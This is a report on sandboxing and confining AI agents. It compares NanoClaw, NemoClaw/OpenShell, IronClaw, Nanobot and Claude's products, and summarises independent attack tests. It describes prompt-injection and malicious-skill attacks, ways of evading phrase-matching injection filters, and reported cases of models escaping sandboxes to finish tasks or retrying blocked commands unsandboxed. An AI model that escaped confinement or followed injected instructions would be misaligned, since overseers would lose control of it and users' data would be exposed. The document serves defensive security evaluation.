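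OneCLI needs especially careful review because it holds every key. Before the November test release, its database used the same default password in every standard installation. That release added a command to change the password, but users have to run it themselves.

### Mail and documents inside the container

Redpanda's *OpenClaw is not for the enterprise* (2026) quotes an online comment that compares sandboxing an agent to giving a dog important documents, worrying that it will eat them, and then shutting it in a crate with the documents. Redpanda sells a competing way to control agents, but the objection is sound. Dana's agent has to read her mail to help with it, and a stronger container wouldn't change that.

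NanoClaw's developers agree. Their *Security model* concedes that "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated". They recommend giving each agent access to less, so that an agent that talks to strangers doesn't share a group with confidential files. Narrower credentials would help in the same way. But some of Dana's tasks need both applicants' emails and personnel records.

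Approvals help only if the company also controls the network. If Dana's agent has to ask before sending email but has open internet access, it can post the contents of her mailbox to a website without asking. With lockdown on, all of the agent's traffic has to pass through the gateway, where the company can set rules and keep records. The company should require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm, so that people keep reading the requests.

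### What a large company would still lack

NanoClaw's website describes it as "built for the individual user". It has administrators, approvals and separate groups, but the main security settings are in files on each machine. A company with hundreds of installations would need its own way to distribute those settings and stop employees from changing them.

A large company would also have trouble keeping track of the code. To add a feature, a user typically runs a skill that tells a coding agent how to modify NanoClaw, so two installations can contain different code. This means an agent rewrites the software that confines agents, which Cohen defends by saying that the owner reviews each change before accepting it. A company could review the changes once and give everyone the same approved version, but it would then have to merge each official update into its own copy. Cohen admits that updates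 have frustrated people with modified copies. The November test release alone lists eight changes that require action from some users.

That release supports least privilege by giving new agent groups only the key for their AI model. An administrator grants any others. With at least one older version of OneCLI, a new group received every key. On 19 November, the stable version of NanoClaw did not yet include this change.

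The Cohen brothers' company, NanoCo, sells some of what is missing. It raised $12 million in May to offer companies an assistant for every employee. VentureBeat reports that NanoClaw will remain free and open source. NanoCo builds and maintains a custom version for each customer. Its AWS Marketplace listing is for an assistant that runs inside the customer's own Amazon cloud account, with audit records and customer-set policies. The Enterprise AI Show's *Securing AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a September interview with Cohen, also covers microVM isolation and gives a breakdown of costs.

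These features would meet several of an enterprise security team's main requirements, but the descriptions come from the seller, so a buyer would need to test the features. Cohen's argument about readable code would apply to them only if NanoCo also let customers read the code behind them. According to the AWS listing, teams at Google, Oracle and T-Mobile use NanoClaw, but that doesn't establish that their security departments approved it.

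## NemoClaw: an existing agent inside a controlled runtime

Cohen responded to OpenClaw's weaknesses by writing a different agent, whereas NVIDIA kept OpenClaw. NVIDIA's open-source NemoClaw, released as an early preview on 16 March 2026, installs a fresh copy of OpenClaw inside a sandbox and enforces the limits from outside. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), this requires no changes to the agent's code.

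The limits come from OpenShell, a separate NVIDIA runtime that can also confine other agents. NVIDIA lists Claude Code and Codex among them. NemoClaw is a ready-made setup for OpenShell that supplies the agent, the container image and a starting set of rules.

When OpenClaw uses OpenShell for its own sandbox, its gateway and plugins stay on the host. NemoClaw puts them in the sandbox too. This protects the host better, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in the gateway or a chat adapter would still be inside the sandbox.

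### The layers around the agent

Installation starts from a blueprint, a versioned package that holds the container image, the network policy and the settings for the agent and its model. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* explains that NemoClaw checks the package's fingerprint before applying it, much as an installer checks a package against a lockfile. The sandbox normally runs as a container, so on a Linux machine it shares the host's kernel. OpenShell then applies these limits:

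| Layer | Default limit | Can an operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can write to its own folder and a temporary one, and can only read system folders | No |
| Processes | The agent can't gain extra rights or make certain dangerous system calls | No |
| Network | OpenShell blocks every connection that the policy doesn't list | Yes |
| Models | Requests go only to the provider the operator chose | Yes |

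OpenShell enforces the file rules partly through Linux's Landlock feature. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes this enforcement as "best-effort", so a company should confirm that it works on its own machines.

OpenShell and OpenClaw each have a component called a gateway. OpenClaw's gateway receives messages and runs inside the sandbox, while OpenShell's gateway manages the sandboxes from outside. According to NemoClaw's documentation, OpenShell's gateway also filters the sandboxes' traffic, but NVIDIA (2026) attributes the filtering to OpenShell's supervisor, a separate component that also runs outside the sandbox.

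The agent never receives the key for its AI model. Its settings contain a placeholder, which OpenShell replaces with the real key as an approved request leaves the sandbox. OpenShell handles access tokens for the MCP servers it manages in the same way. NanoClaw's OneCLI uses much the same method. A manipulated agent can still use the service without having the key or token. Some credentials do stay inside the sandbox, such as the login created when a user connects WhatsApp by scanning a code.

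### How OpenShell applies a policy to a request

Suppose the analyst from the weather example runs OpenClaw in NemoClaw. The company has written one policy entry for the weather service, modelled on NemoClaw's own entry for OpenClaw's documentation site, which the agent may read but not write to. In plain words, the entry is:

- **Program:** OpenClaw
- **Address:** the weather service, on the standard port for encrypted web traffic
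- **Requests:** reading only
- **Pages:** forecasts only

When the analyst asks for next week's weather, the request goes through these checks, which NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes:

1. OpenClaw asks for the forecast. All traffic leaving the sandbox has to go through OpenShell, so the request arrives there first.
2. OpenShell asks the kernel which program file is making the request, so a program can't pass as OpenClaw by changing its displayed name. It also compares the file's fingerprint with the one it recorded when the program first connected, in case someone has replaced the file.
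3. OpenShell finds the address and port in the policy.
4. It decrypts the request and sees that OpenClaw wants to read a forecast page. Everything matches, so it forwards the request.

Now suppose the forecast contains an injected instruction, and the agent tries to send the spreadsheet to a website that isn't in the policy. OpenShell blocks the connection and logs it, then shows the address, port and program to the operator, who decides whether to allow the connection. OpenShell doesn't need to detect the injection to do this, and would block the same connection if the analyst had asked for it.

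If the operator approves, the new address stays in the policy after the sandbox restarts. Resetting the policy to remove it requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. On a laptop, the operator may well be the analyst, who has no particular reason to know whether an unfamiliar address is safe.

If the agent tried to upload the spreadsheet to the weather service instead, OpenShell would block it because the entry permits only reading. However, NVIDIA warns that data could still leave through any allowed address.

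Some entries are less precise than this one. The standard npm preset, for example, checks only the program, address and port, because inspecting each request would break the connection with a recent version of Node, the software that runs npm.

### The default rules

During setup, the user chooses one of four tiers, which add permissions to a basic policy:

| Tier | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing by default |
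| Balanced (the default) | Package indexes, AI models from Hugging Face, and web search if the user selects it |
| Open | All of that, plus chat apps, Outlook, Jira, weather and reference sites |
| Personal | Any public or private address on the two standard web ports, with a few exceptions and no approval request |

The default is permissive for a large company. It lets an agent install any package from npm or PyPI, though NVIDIA's security guidance recommends allowing only repositories the company has validated. NVIDIA recommends the Restricted tier for always-on assistants that need little outside access. Even in that tier, agents can reach ClawHub, where attackers published hundreds of malicious skills, unless the operator removes ClawHub from the basic policy.

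The Personal tier is even riskier on a work laptop, because private addresses include a company's internal systems. NVIDIA says to use it only for trusted personal work, so a company would need to stop employees from choosing it. OpenShell's policy prover can help by checking whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit the organisation has set.

### Wrapping compared with rewriting

The main benefit of wrapping is that users keep OpenClaw's features, including its skills, plugins and chat adapters, whereas NanoClaw's users have to add the ones they want to a smaller program. NVIDIA can also adopt OpenClaw's security fixes without porting them to a rewritten codebase. The same method works for other agents, and by late November NVIDIA also offered NemoClaw for Hermes and LangChain's Deep Agents Code.

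Compatibility has limits. NVIDIA has to build and maintain an adapter for each agent it supports, and a feature stops working if the policy blocks an address it needs. The basic policy doesn't include GitHub or any chat platform, for example, so the operator has to enable each one.

Wrapping also adds code, because a company runs NVIDIA's software as well as all of OpenClaw. As with Claude Code in NanoClaw, its security team can concentrate on the parts outside the sandbox, mainly OpenShell, Docker and the kernel, but those parts have dependencies of their own. For example, NemoClaw has an experimental option that picks the cheapest suitable model for each request, and in May NVIDIA documented it as a LiteLLM proxy running on the host. A company that turned it on would be running LiteLLM outside the sandbox, and attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March and October.

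Wrapping the agent in NemoClaw would limit the MemTensor attack. The malicious memory plugin would run inside the sandbox, where it could still read every prompt but would find a placeholder instead of the model key. OpenShell would also block connections to any address the policy didn't list, unless the company had chosen the Personal tier.

### Sharing inside the sandbox

If Dana and Luis share one copy of OpenClaw inside one sandbox, Luis can still ask the agent for Dana's letter. OpenShell won't block this, because the agent reads the letter from OpenClaw's own files and needs no outside connection except to the approved AI model.

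The solution is to give Dana and Luis separate sandboxes. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026), each OpenShell sandbox has its own policy, so only Dana's could have access to the personnel database. OpenClaw's developers give the same advice about gateways.

NVIDIA is open about this division of labour. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* lists the protections that NemoClaw leaves entirely to OpenClaw. Among them are:

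- detecting prompt injection
- deciding which tools the agent may call
- scanning skills before installation
- controlling who may message the agent
- limiting which earlier messages the agent can see

Some of these protections are weak. OpenClaw's injection filter works partly by matching familiar phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and an attacker can avoid these phrases by using different words.

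NemoClaw's standard setup may also make OpenClaw's internal protections easier to defeat. OpenClaw's gateway and the agent run under the same user account in the sandbox, so a manipulated agent can interfere with the gateway or impersonate it. The agent can also rewrite OpenClaw's configuration. If a company relied on OpenClaw's settings to hide Dana's sessions from Luis, the agent might be able to change those settings. NVIDIA tells users to treat OpenShell's policy and credential store as the real boundary.

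OpenClaw's own sandbox makes the opposite trade-off, protecting the gateway better and the host less well.

### Identity, monitoring and governance

An enterprise needs more than a network policy to control an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues argued in 2025, before NemoClaw existed, that the permissions an agent should have depend on what the user has just asked for. A NemoClaw policy applies to the sandbox and stays the same between requests unless an operator changes it. The analyst's agent can therefore reach the weather service even when its task is to summarise a contract.

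The policy checks also identify only the program making a request. If Dana and Luis share a sandbox, their requests come from the same program, so OpenShell can't distinguish them. To trace a request to an employee, a company needs either a separate sandbox for each person or records from OpenClaw.

Another gap is monitoring, which the security engineer akingscote treats as a separate layer from isolation. OpenShell logs the connections it blocks, but its policy checks each request separately, so an agent that normally sends five emails a day could send five hundred through a permitted mail service without breaking any rule about addresses. Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that companies can connect their own monitoring tools and credential stores to OpenShell. NVIDIA also offers monitoring hardware. An AI-generated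 summary on its technical blog describes network processors that monitor agents from outside the host's main processor and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of a policy violation.

OpenShell's policy prover can check policies against a ceiling, but people still have to set the ceiling. They also have to decide who may approve a blocked address and how often to review past approvals. If each employee approves requests on a separate laptop, the policies will gradually diverge.

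### Maturity and use

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) still describe NemoClaw as an early preview. In May, NVIDIA's instructions on GitHub warned that it was "not production-ready" and that its behaviour could change without notice. The *Release Notes* date version 0.0.135 to 15 October, so if NVIDIA skipped no version numbers, it had issued about two releases every three days since March. A company that tests every update would have as much trouble keeping up with NemoClaw as with OpenClaw, and would also have to test the two together.

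OpenShell has wider support. On 10 November, NVIDIA announced it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that also hosts Kubernetes. It joins at the foundation's entry level for early projects, which is confusingly also called "Sandbox". Barkley writes that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell, but names none of them.

On 1 December, NVIDIA named ten companies that had adopted OpenShell, including IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow and the security company CrowdStrike. "Adopted" could mean that a company runs its own agents in OpenShell every day, or that it is building OpenShell into a product it sells. The list therefore doesn't show that these companies use OpenShell in production, and it doesn't cover NemoClaw, which is only one way of using OpenShell.

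The closest to a documented enterprise deployment of NemoClaw is at Cadence, which makes chip design software. According to NVIDIA's product page, Cadence cut one stage of checking a chip design from weeks to hours. This claim comes from NemoClaw's maker and covers only speed. It doesn't establish whether Cadence uses the system in routine production or how well the sandbox has worked there.

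## A laboratory test of four open-source agents

Most claims about how well NanoClaw and NemoClaw confine an agent come from their makers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch et al., May 2026) reports an independent test by researchers at the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, the Technical University of Berlin and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy. They tried 16 attacks on the open-source agents OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and at least seven worked on each of the others.

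### The agent as an operating system

Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent faces the same problems as an operating system, which has to keep programs apart, limit what each user may do and control how programs communicate. They match the parts as follows:

| In an agent | In an operating system |
|---|---|
| The model | An untrusted user |
| The runtime, the central program that runs the agent | The kernel |
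| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| Saved memory, settings and credentials | Files on disk |

The model is part of the system, but it makes sense to treat it as an untrusted user because prompt injection can manipulate it, much as a phishing email can trick an honest employee into running malware. An operating system can't rely on its users to be careful, so the kernel should still keep that malware out of other employees' files. Pirch and colleagues likewise want the runtime to enforce its limits whatever the model outputs.

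The analogy also helps identify missing protections. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but none of the four agents deliberately separates the results of different tools. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, which resembles the separately confined stages that Wang and Zheng describe.

The analogy is weakest for prompt injection. A processor can block code from running in memory marked as data, but language models have no reliable equivalent. The researchers therefore recommend recording the source of each piece of text and using ordinary software to check the agent's actions.

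### IronClaw and Nanobot

The researchers sorted agents into four categories and chose the most popular GitHub project in each: OpenClaw for the original design, NemoClaw for the wrapper, IronClaw for agents that put security first, and Nanobot for agents with little code.

IronClaw is NEAR AI's reimplementation of OpenClaw in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. It runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly, a format for code that runs in a confined environment. According to NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, the project's GitHub page, each tool needs explicit permission to make web requests, use secrets or call other tools. Like NanoClaw and NemoClaw, IronClaw adds credentials to requests outside the sandbox. It also scans the traffic for leaked secrets. Pirch and colleagues note that the WebAssembly sandbox covers only tools the agent calls directly. Tools from MCP servers run outside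 it, just as they run outside Codex's sandbox.

Nanobot is a personal project that Xubin Ren launched on 2 February 2026. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, and most other functions are tools that use the same interface as third-party ones. Pirch and colleagues approve of this design but add that moving code out of the core improves security only if the moved code has fewer rights.

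Nanobot's defaults have become stricter. Early versions let anyone message the agent if the owner left the list of permitted senders empty. Later versions refuse everyone until the owner adds a name, according to Nanobot's documentation. In April, according to its release notes, Nanobot added a sandbox for commands and stopped the command tool from exposing the host's environment settings to the model. The sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default.

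Nanobot also used to depend on LiteLLM. According to Nanobot's change log, the developers removed the dependency from the source code on 21 March, three days before attackers poisoned LiteLLM. But the first packaged release without LiteLLM came out on 27 March, so someone who installed Nanobot's package on the day of the attack may still have received the malware.

### How the researchers ran the tests

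Each agent ran in its own virtual machine. Before every test, the researchers restored the machine from a saved copy with the agent freshly configured, so nothing left over from one attack could affect the next.

The researchers judged the outcome using eBPF, a Linux feature that can report events from inside the kernel. They watched for actual results, such as a write to a protected file or a connection to a particular address, instead of searching the agent's replies for certain words. This meant they could detect a change even if the agent later undid it. They also monitored any other programs the agent started, including those in containers.

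In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attacker can already message the agent, as Luis in sales could on a shared installation. In the other five, the attacker supplies a malicious skill. The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. The main tests all used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

The researchers gave each attack up to three attempts and counted it as a success if any worked. This is reasonable for a security test, because real attackers can also try again, but it doesn't measure how often an attack works. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. One that works 10% of the time has a 73% chance of failing all three and being recorded as stopped.

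### The results

In this table, "yes" means that the attack succeeded and a dash means that the scenario did not apply to that agent.

| Group | The attacker's aim | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of tools | Run a command nobody approved | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| | Run unreviewed code from outside | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Process isolation | Read another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
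| | Change another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Read another skill's data | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| | Falsify the agent's memory | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| | Identify the agent's other users | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandboxing | Change the agent's own program | Yes | No | No | No |
| | Read its standing instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| | Read secrets in its environment | Yes | No | No | No |
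| | Read saved credentials | Yes | No | No | No |
| | Change its settings | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Network filtering | Send an unauthorised message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Open any web address | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logging | Alter the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Evade the security audit | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but more scenarios applied to Nanobot, so its attack success rate is lower. The next table gives the rates and compares the agents on the 12 scenarios that applied to all four.

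| Scenarios | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that applied | 16 of 16 (100%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| The 12 that applied to every agent | 12 (100%) | 7 (58%) | 7 (58%) | 4 (33%) |
| Sandboxing group | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All other groups | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 10 |

NemoClaw did as well as IronClaw on the shared scenarios. Its total is worse only because the four scenarios that did not apply to IronClaw all succeeded against NemoClaw. Pirch and colleagues say some of those four did not apply because IronClaw has fewer features, which is a real protection only for a company that doesn't need the missing ones.

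OpenClaw's result surprised the researchers, because the project has a published threat model and some policy enforcement. They blame its many features and its immature code, which did not always do what the documentation described. For example, its automated audit looked for one kind of dangerous code but missed simple variations in how it was written.

### What the sandboxes stopped

NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot ran with some form of sandbox. Attacks in the sandboxing group succeeded against them in 2 of 15 tests, compared with 23 of 28 in the other groups. The two successful attacks involved IronClaw's settings and NemoClaw's standing instructions, and Pirch and colleagues attributed both to minor mistakes.

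The sandboxes did not separate users who shared an agent. All four agents let one user read another's data, so Luis in sales could have obtained Dana's dismissal letter from any of them. Nanobot did somewhat better than the others because it prevented one user from changing another's data or finding out who else used the agent.

All four agents also sent messages to people outside the conversation, although their developers had designed them mainly to reply. In a company, an attacker could use this to send a convincing request to Dana's colleagues from an account they trust. NanoClaw, which the researchers did not test, delivers answers only to approved chats and might have resisted this attack.

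NemoClaw was the only agent that refused to open an arbitrary web address. IronClaw failed this test even though NEAR AI advertises a list of approved addresses. This was probably because the list covered only tools in the WebAssembly sandbox, and the agent could reach the web in other ways. A company that reads "approved addresses only" in a product description should therefore ask which parts of the product the rule covers.

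Pirch and colleagues think developers could improve their agents considerably by combining protections that at least one of the agents already has. The results support this, since 10 of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent. The other six, including four of the five that used malicious skills, worked on every agent to which they applied. Malicious skills are therefore a problem even for agents whose sandbox protects the host well.

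### Whether the comparison is fair

The researchers used recommended default settings where they could. OpenClaw and Nanobot both have their sandboxes off by default. The researchers left OpenClaw's off for that reason, but turned Nanobot's on because the project's instructions recommend it. OpenClaw's developers also recommend a sandbox for companies, as part of their hardened setup, so the researchers did not treat the two agents equally.

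This greatly affects the ranking. If Nanobot had run without its sandbox and all five attacks in the sandboxing group had then succeeded, its attack success rate would have risen from 47% to 80%. OpenClaw would probably have stopped some of the attacks with its sandbox on. Nobody has run either test. Nanobot's low rate is weak evidence that less code makes an agent safer, because the test didn't separate the effect of its small size from that of its sandbox.

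Pirch and colleagues defend their use of default settings, arguing that typical users can't be expected to understand every setting and that software should be safe without expert configuration. This is a good argument for copies employees install themselves. But a central security team would change the settings, so it can learn less from the OpenClaw results about what to expect.

Some of the tests also check for protections that OpenClaw's developers do not promise, since the project supports only one trust boundary per gateway. The attack on Dana's letter therefore confirms a documented limit. The result is still useful to a company that might otherwise assume separate chat accounts keep employees' data separate.

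The totals also give every scenario equal weight. Reading an agent's standing instructions counts as much as changing its program, even though changing the program could let an attacker take over the host. Two agents with the same total could therefore pose very different risks.

Other differences in the setup probably mattered less. The researchers used Telegram for NemoClaw and another chat system, Matrix, for the other three agents. They also had to fix a bug in NemoClaw's installation before testing it.

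### How much the model matters

The researchers repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models. The table gives the number of successful attacks.

| Model | OpenClaw, of 16 | IronClaw, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (main test) | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit this conclusion well. Gemini 2.5 Pro at first refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection overcame the refusal. GPT-5.5 carried out most of the same attack but then hid the secret in its answer, which accounts for the single difference in the IronClaw column.

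OpenClaw enforced few limits, so the outcome of an attack depended heavily on whether the model complied with the attacker's request. With GPT-5.5, all five attacks in the sandboxing group failed, even though OpenClaw had no sandbox. The ranking of OpenClaw and IronClaw also reversed with GPT-5.5. On the 12 scenarios that applied to both agents, two attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and six on IronClaw. IronClaw's own limits stopped several attacks with every model, but the models seldom refused the remaining ones.

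The lower numbers probably make OpenClaw look safer than it is, because a determined attacker would rework the prompts for each model and the researchers, to save money, did not. Three attacks worked on OpenClaw with all four models: reading another user's data, reading another skill's data and evading the audit. A company that relies on a better model would still be exposed to these three, and would have to retest the other attacks whenever it changed models.

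### Later research

Pirch and colleagues reported the weaknesses to all four projects, but none appears to have published a reply. Nobody appears to have repeated the 16 scenarios. The researchers promised to release their tests once the paper is accepted for publication, which would make an exact repetition much easier.

The nearest independent check came a month later, in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a smaller variant of OpenClaw with added defences, using five models. They planted marked credentials in each agent's workspace and checked whether the markers appeared where they shouldn't, such as in outgoing messages or logs. Between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination of agent and model.

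Their results show more clearly that both the model and the software around it matter. With GPT-5.4, SeClaw reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 22%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already about 22% on every platform, so the extra defences made almost no difference. But a good model did not help against malicious plugins, which succeeded every time on platforms without hardening. Niu and colleagues also found that part of SeClaw's improvement came from removing features, including the loader for plugins that come with skills. As with IronClaw's four missing scenarios, this means an agent can score well partly by doing less.

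Other researchers have tested more products. In April, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had already tried 205 cases on OpenClaw and five related agents. In October, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems with four leading models. It found that attacks succeeded more than half the time on most of the systems, and that the safer ones lost much of their usefulness.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) reaches a similar view of NemoClaw by examining its design. It credits NemoClaw with hardening the environment the agent runs in, but notes that NemoClaw doesn't separate instructions from data or track information as it moves between tools. It rates IronClaw's protection as broader but incomplete.

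Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) respond most directly to the operating-system analogy in *Ring-0 by Default*. They agree that agents lack an operating system's protections but object that Pirch and colleagues began with the parts an agent has, which makes it easy to overlook missing ones. They started instead with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in agents. Only 11 had a true equivalent, and 65 were missing altogether. They also treat the model as the processor rather than as a user.

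They then tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents of a kind that Pirch and colleagues had excluded. Many access checks applied only to individual tools, so an agent could sometimes use one tool to do what another had blocked. Helper agents also inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. These experiments suggest that weak internal separation isn't limited to OpenClaw and its relatives, though they don't confirm the earlier scores. Li and colleagues argue that most existing defences confine the whole agent or review its add-ons but leave its internal parts unprotected, a criticism the May results also suggest.

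### Newer versions

All four agents have changed since the test, which included OpenClaw 2026.4.15 and IronClaw 0.24.0. OpenClaw has reached version 2.0, but its sandbox is still off by default and its agents can still read every session on the gateway, so the attack on Dana's letter would probably still work.

IronClaw has changed the most. The next release, 0.25.0, added a central record of which user owns what and separate tool permissions for each user, according to NEAR AI's release notes. These changes address the scenarios in which one user reached another's data, but the notes don't establish that they stop the attacks. NEAR AI then rebuilt the whole agent. *Introducing IronClaw 1.0* (27 July 2026) describes a single checkpoint that every action has to pass and a shared installation for teams, in which even administrators can't see individual workspaces by default. The announcement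 cites three benchmark results in support of the new design, but they measure how well the agent completes tasks, not how well it resists attack.

NEAR AI's notes for IronClaw 1.0.0 told companies using the older version to start afresh and reconnect their accounts, because the new version couldn't import old settings or data. The commands for managing extensions and skills also returned an error in the configuration called `production`. By 19 August the project had reached version 1.3.0, which, according to NEAR AI, lets administrators limit the models that employees can choose. The seven successful attacks were against software that NEAR AI has since replaced, so a company considering IronClaw now would need to test the current version itself.

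## Claude's products: three degrees of isolation

The four agents in the Berlin test are open source, so anyone can install a copy and attack it. Companies that buy a commercial agent depend more on what the seller tells them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is unusually detailed for a seller's account. It covers claude.ai, a chat service that can also run code; Claude Code, a coding agent that works on a developer's own computer; and Cowork, an agent for general office work. It explains how Anthropic confines each one and where the confinement failed.

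Anthropic is describing its own products here. It chose which failures to publish, and outsiders can't check most of its figures. Still, Willison (2026), a developer who often complains that sandbox products come with too little documentation to trust, praised the account as thorough. Researchers at the security company Check Point have published their own findings on one group of the failures.

### From asking permission to limiting reach

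When Claude Code launched, it could read files without asking but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers, who could read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue, with users paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Users approved about 93% of requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

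A controlled test gives better evidence of whether users are careless than a high approval rate does, because most of the requests were probably harmless. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

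The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers on their own systems and may have been less careful. That wouldn't explain why they got worse as the session went on, a decline that approval fatigue predicts.

Anthropic's alternative was to limit what the agent can reach, so that it needs to ask permission less often. If a command can write only to the project folder and can't use the network, the user has little to gain from approving it first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that a process sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox has to restrict file access as well as network access, because a manipulated agent could otherwise escape by changing system files.

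Limits also help when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction. The possible damage also keeps growing. In 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine.

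### The three designs

The table shows the designs as they stood in May 2026, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session | A process sandbox on the developer's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What commands can see | Files in that session | Nearly every file on the computer, though they can change only a few folders | Folders the user has connected |
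| Where the user's credentials sit | On the user's computer, out of reach | On the same computer, where commands can read them unless someone blocks this | In the computer's keychain, outside the VM |
| Who must judge risky commands | Nobody | The developer | Nobody, because the VM's limits always apply |
| Main cost | The agent can't work directly on the user's files | It depends on users who understand commands | A full VM has to start, and security software can't see inside it |

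With claude.ai, no code runs on the user's machine, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. It spent most of its review effort on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, because attackers had been testing gVisor for years.

Claude Code needs the developer's files and programs to be useful, so Anthropic confines it more loosely. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and a similar tool, bubblewrap, on Linux. Claude Code's current documentation, also from Anthropic, lists several gaps that matter to a company:

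- The sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on Windows unless the developer runs Claude Code inside a Linux environment there.
- It covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's own file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it.
- Sandboxed commands can read credential files, because there is no built-in list of files to block.
- When the sandbox stops a command, Claude may try to run the same command again without the sandbox.

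An administrator can close much of this gap with central settings that turn the sandbox on for everyone, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid the unsandboxed retry. The administrator can also block access to credential files or give commands placeholders instead of real credentials, as NanoClaw and NemoClaw do. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole Claude Code process inside one boundary, such as a container or VM. Claude Code can't enforce that itself, so a company would need its device management software to stop employees from running a copy outside that boundary.

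Cowork is for people who may never have used a command line. Anthropic decided it couldn't expect them to judge commands, so it confined the commands to a virtual machine (VM) with a fixed boundary. The VM can access only the folders the user connects, which the user can make read-only or protect from deletion. The VM receives a limited token for the session instead of the user's credentials, and the company can revoke that token without affecting the user's login.

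Suppose Dana in human resources connects a folder of job applications to Cowork. An instruction hidden in a CV might get the agent to damage that folder, but a script in the VM couldn't open the dismissal letter she keeps in a different folder. If she also connects her mailbox, the VM doesn't protect her mail.

### Why Anthropic moved parts of Cowork out of the VM

The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside the VM, including the agent loop. This had a security advantage, because no program outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides which commands to confine, and an injected instruction or a tired user could get that program to run a command unconfined.

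However, when the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the VM, so the agent can still answer if the VM fails.

Anthropic says this had minimal impact on security, because the VM still controls which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That reasoning is good for commands and scripts, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* shows that the loop also reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly from the host, subject to permission checks in the application. For these actions, users now depend on a check inside the framework, which is a weaker limit than a VM.

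Local MCP servers moved out of the VM as well. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the VM could break the packages they needed. Some also had to run directly on the computer to work with other programs, such as a database. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that they have the same permissions as any other program on the computer. If Dana installed one to query a personnel database, a malicious version could read all her files, including those she never connected to Cowork. Administrators can turn local MCP servers off.

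### Local and remote MCP servers

A local server's one advantage is that the company can read its code and pin the version. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and its owner can change it at any time after the company has approved it. The cloned Paperclip skills on skills.sh showed the risk of such changes, since they were harmless for only their first six days there. Anthropic continuously reviews the remote connectors in its directory and advises companies to treat all others as untrusted. A company should first test those others with invented data, somewhere a malicious tool could do little harm.

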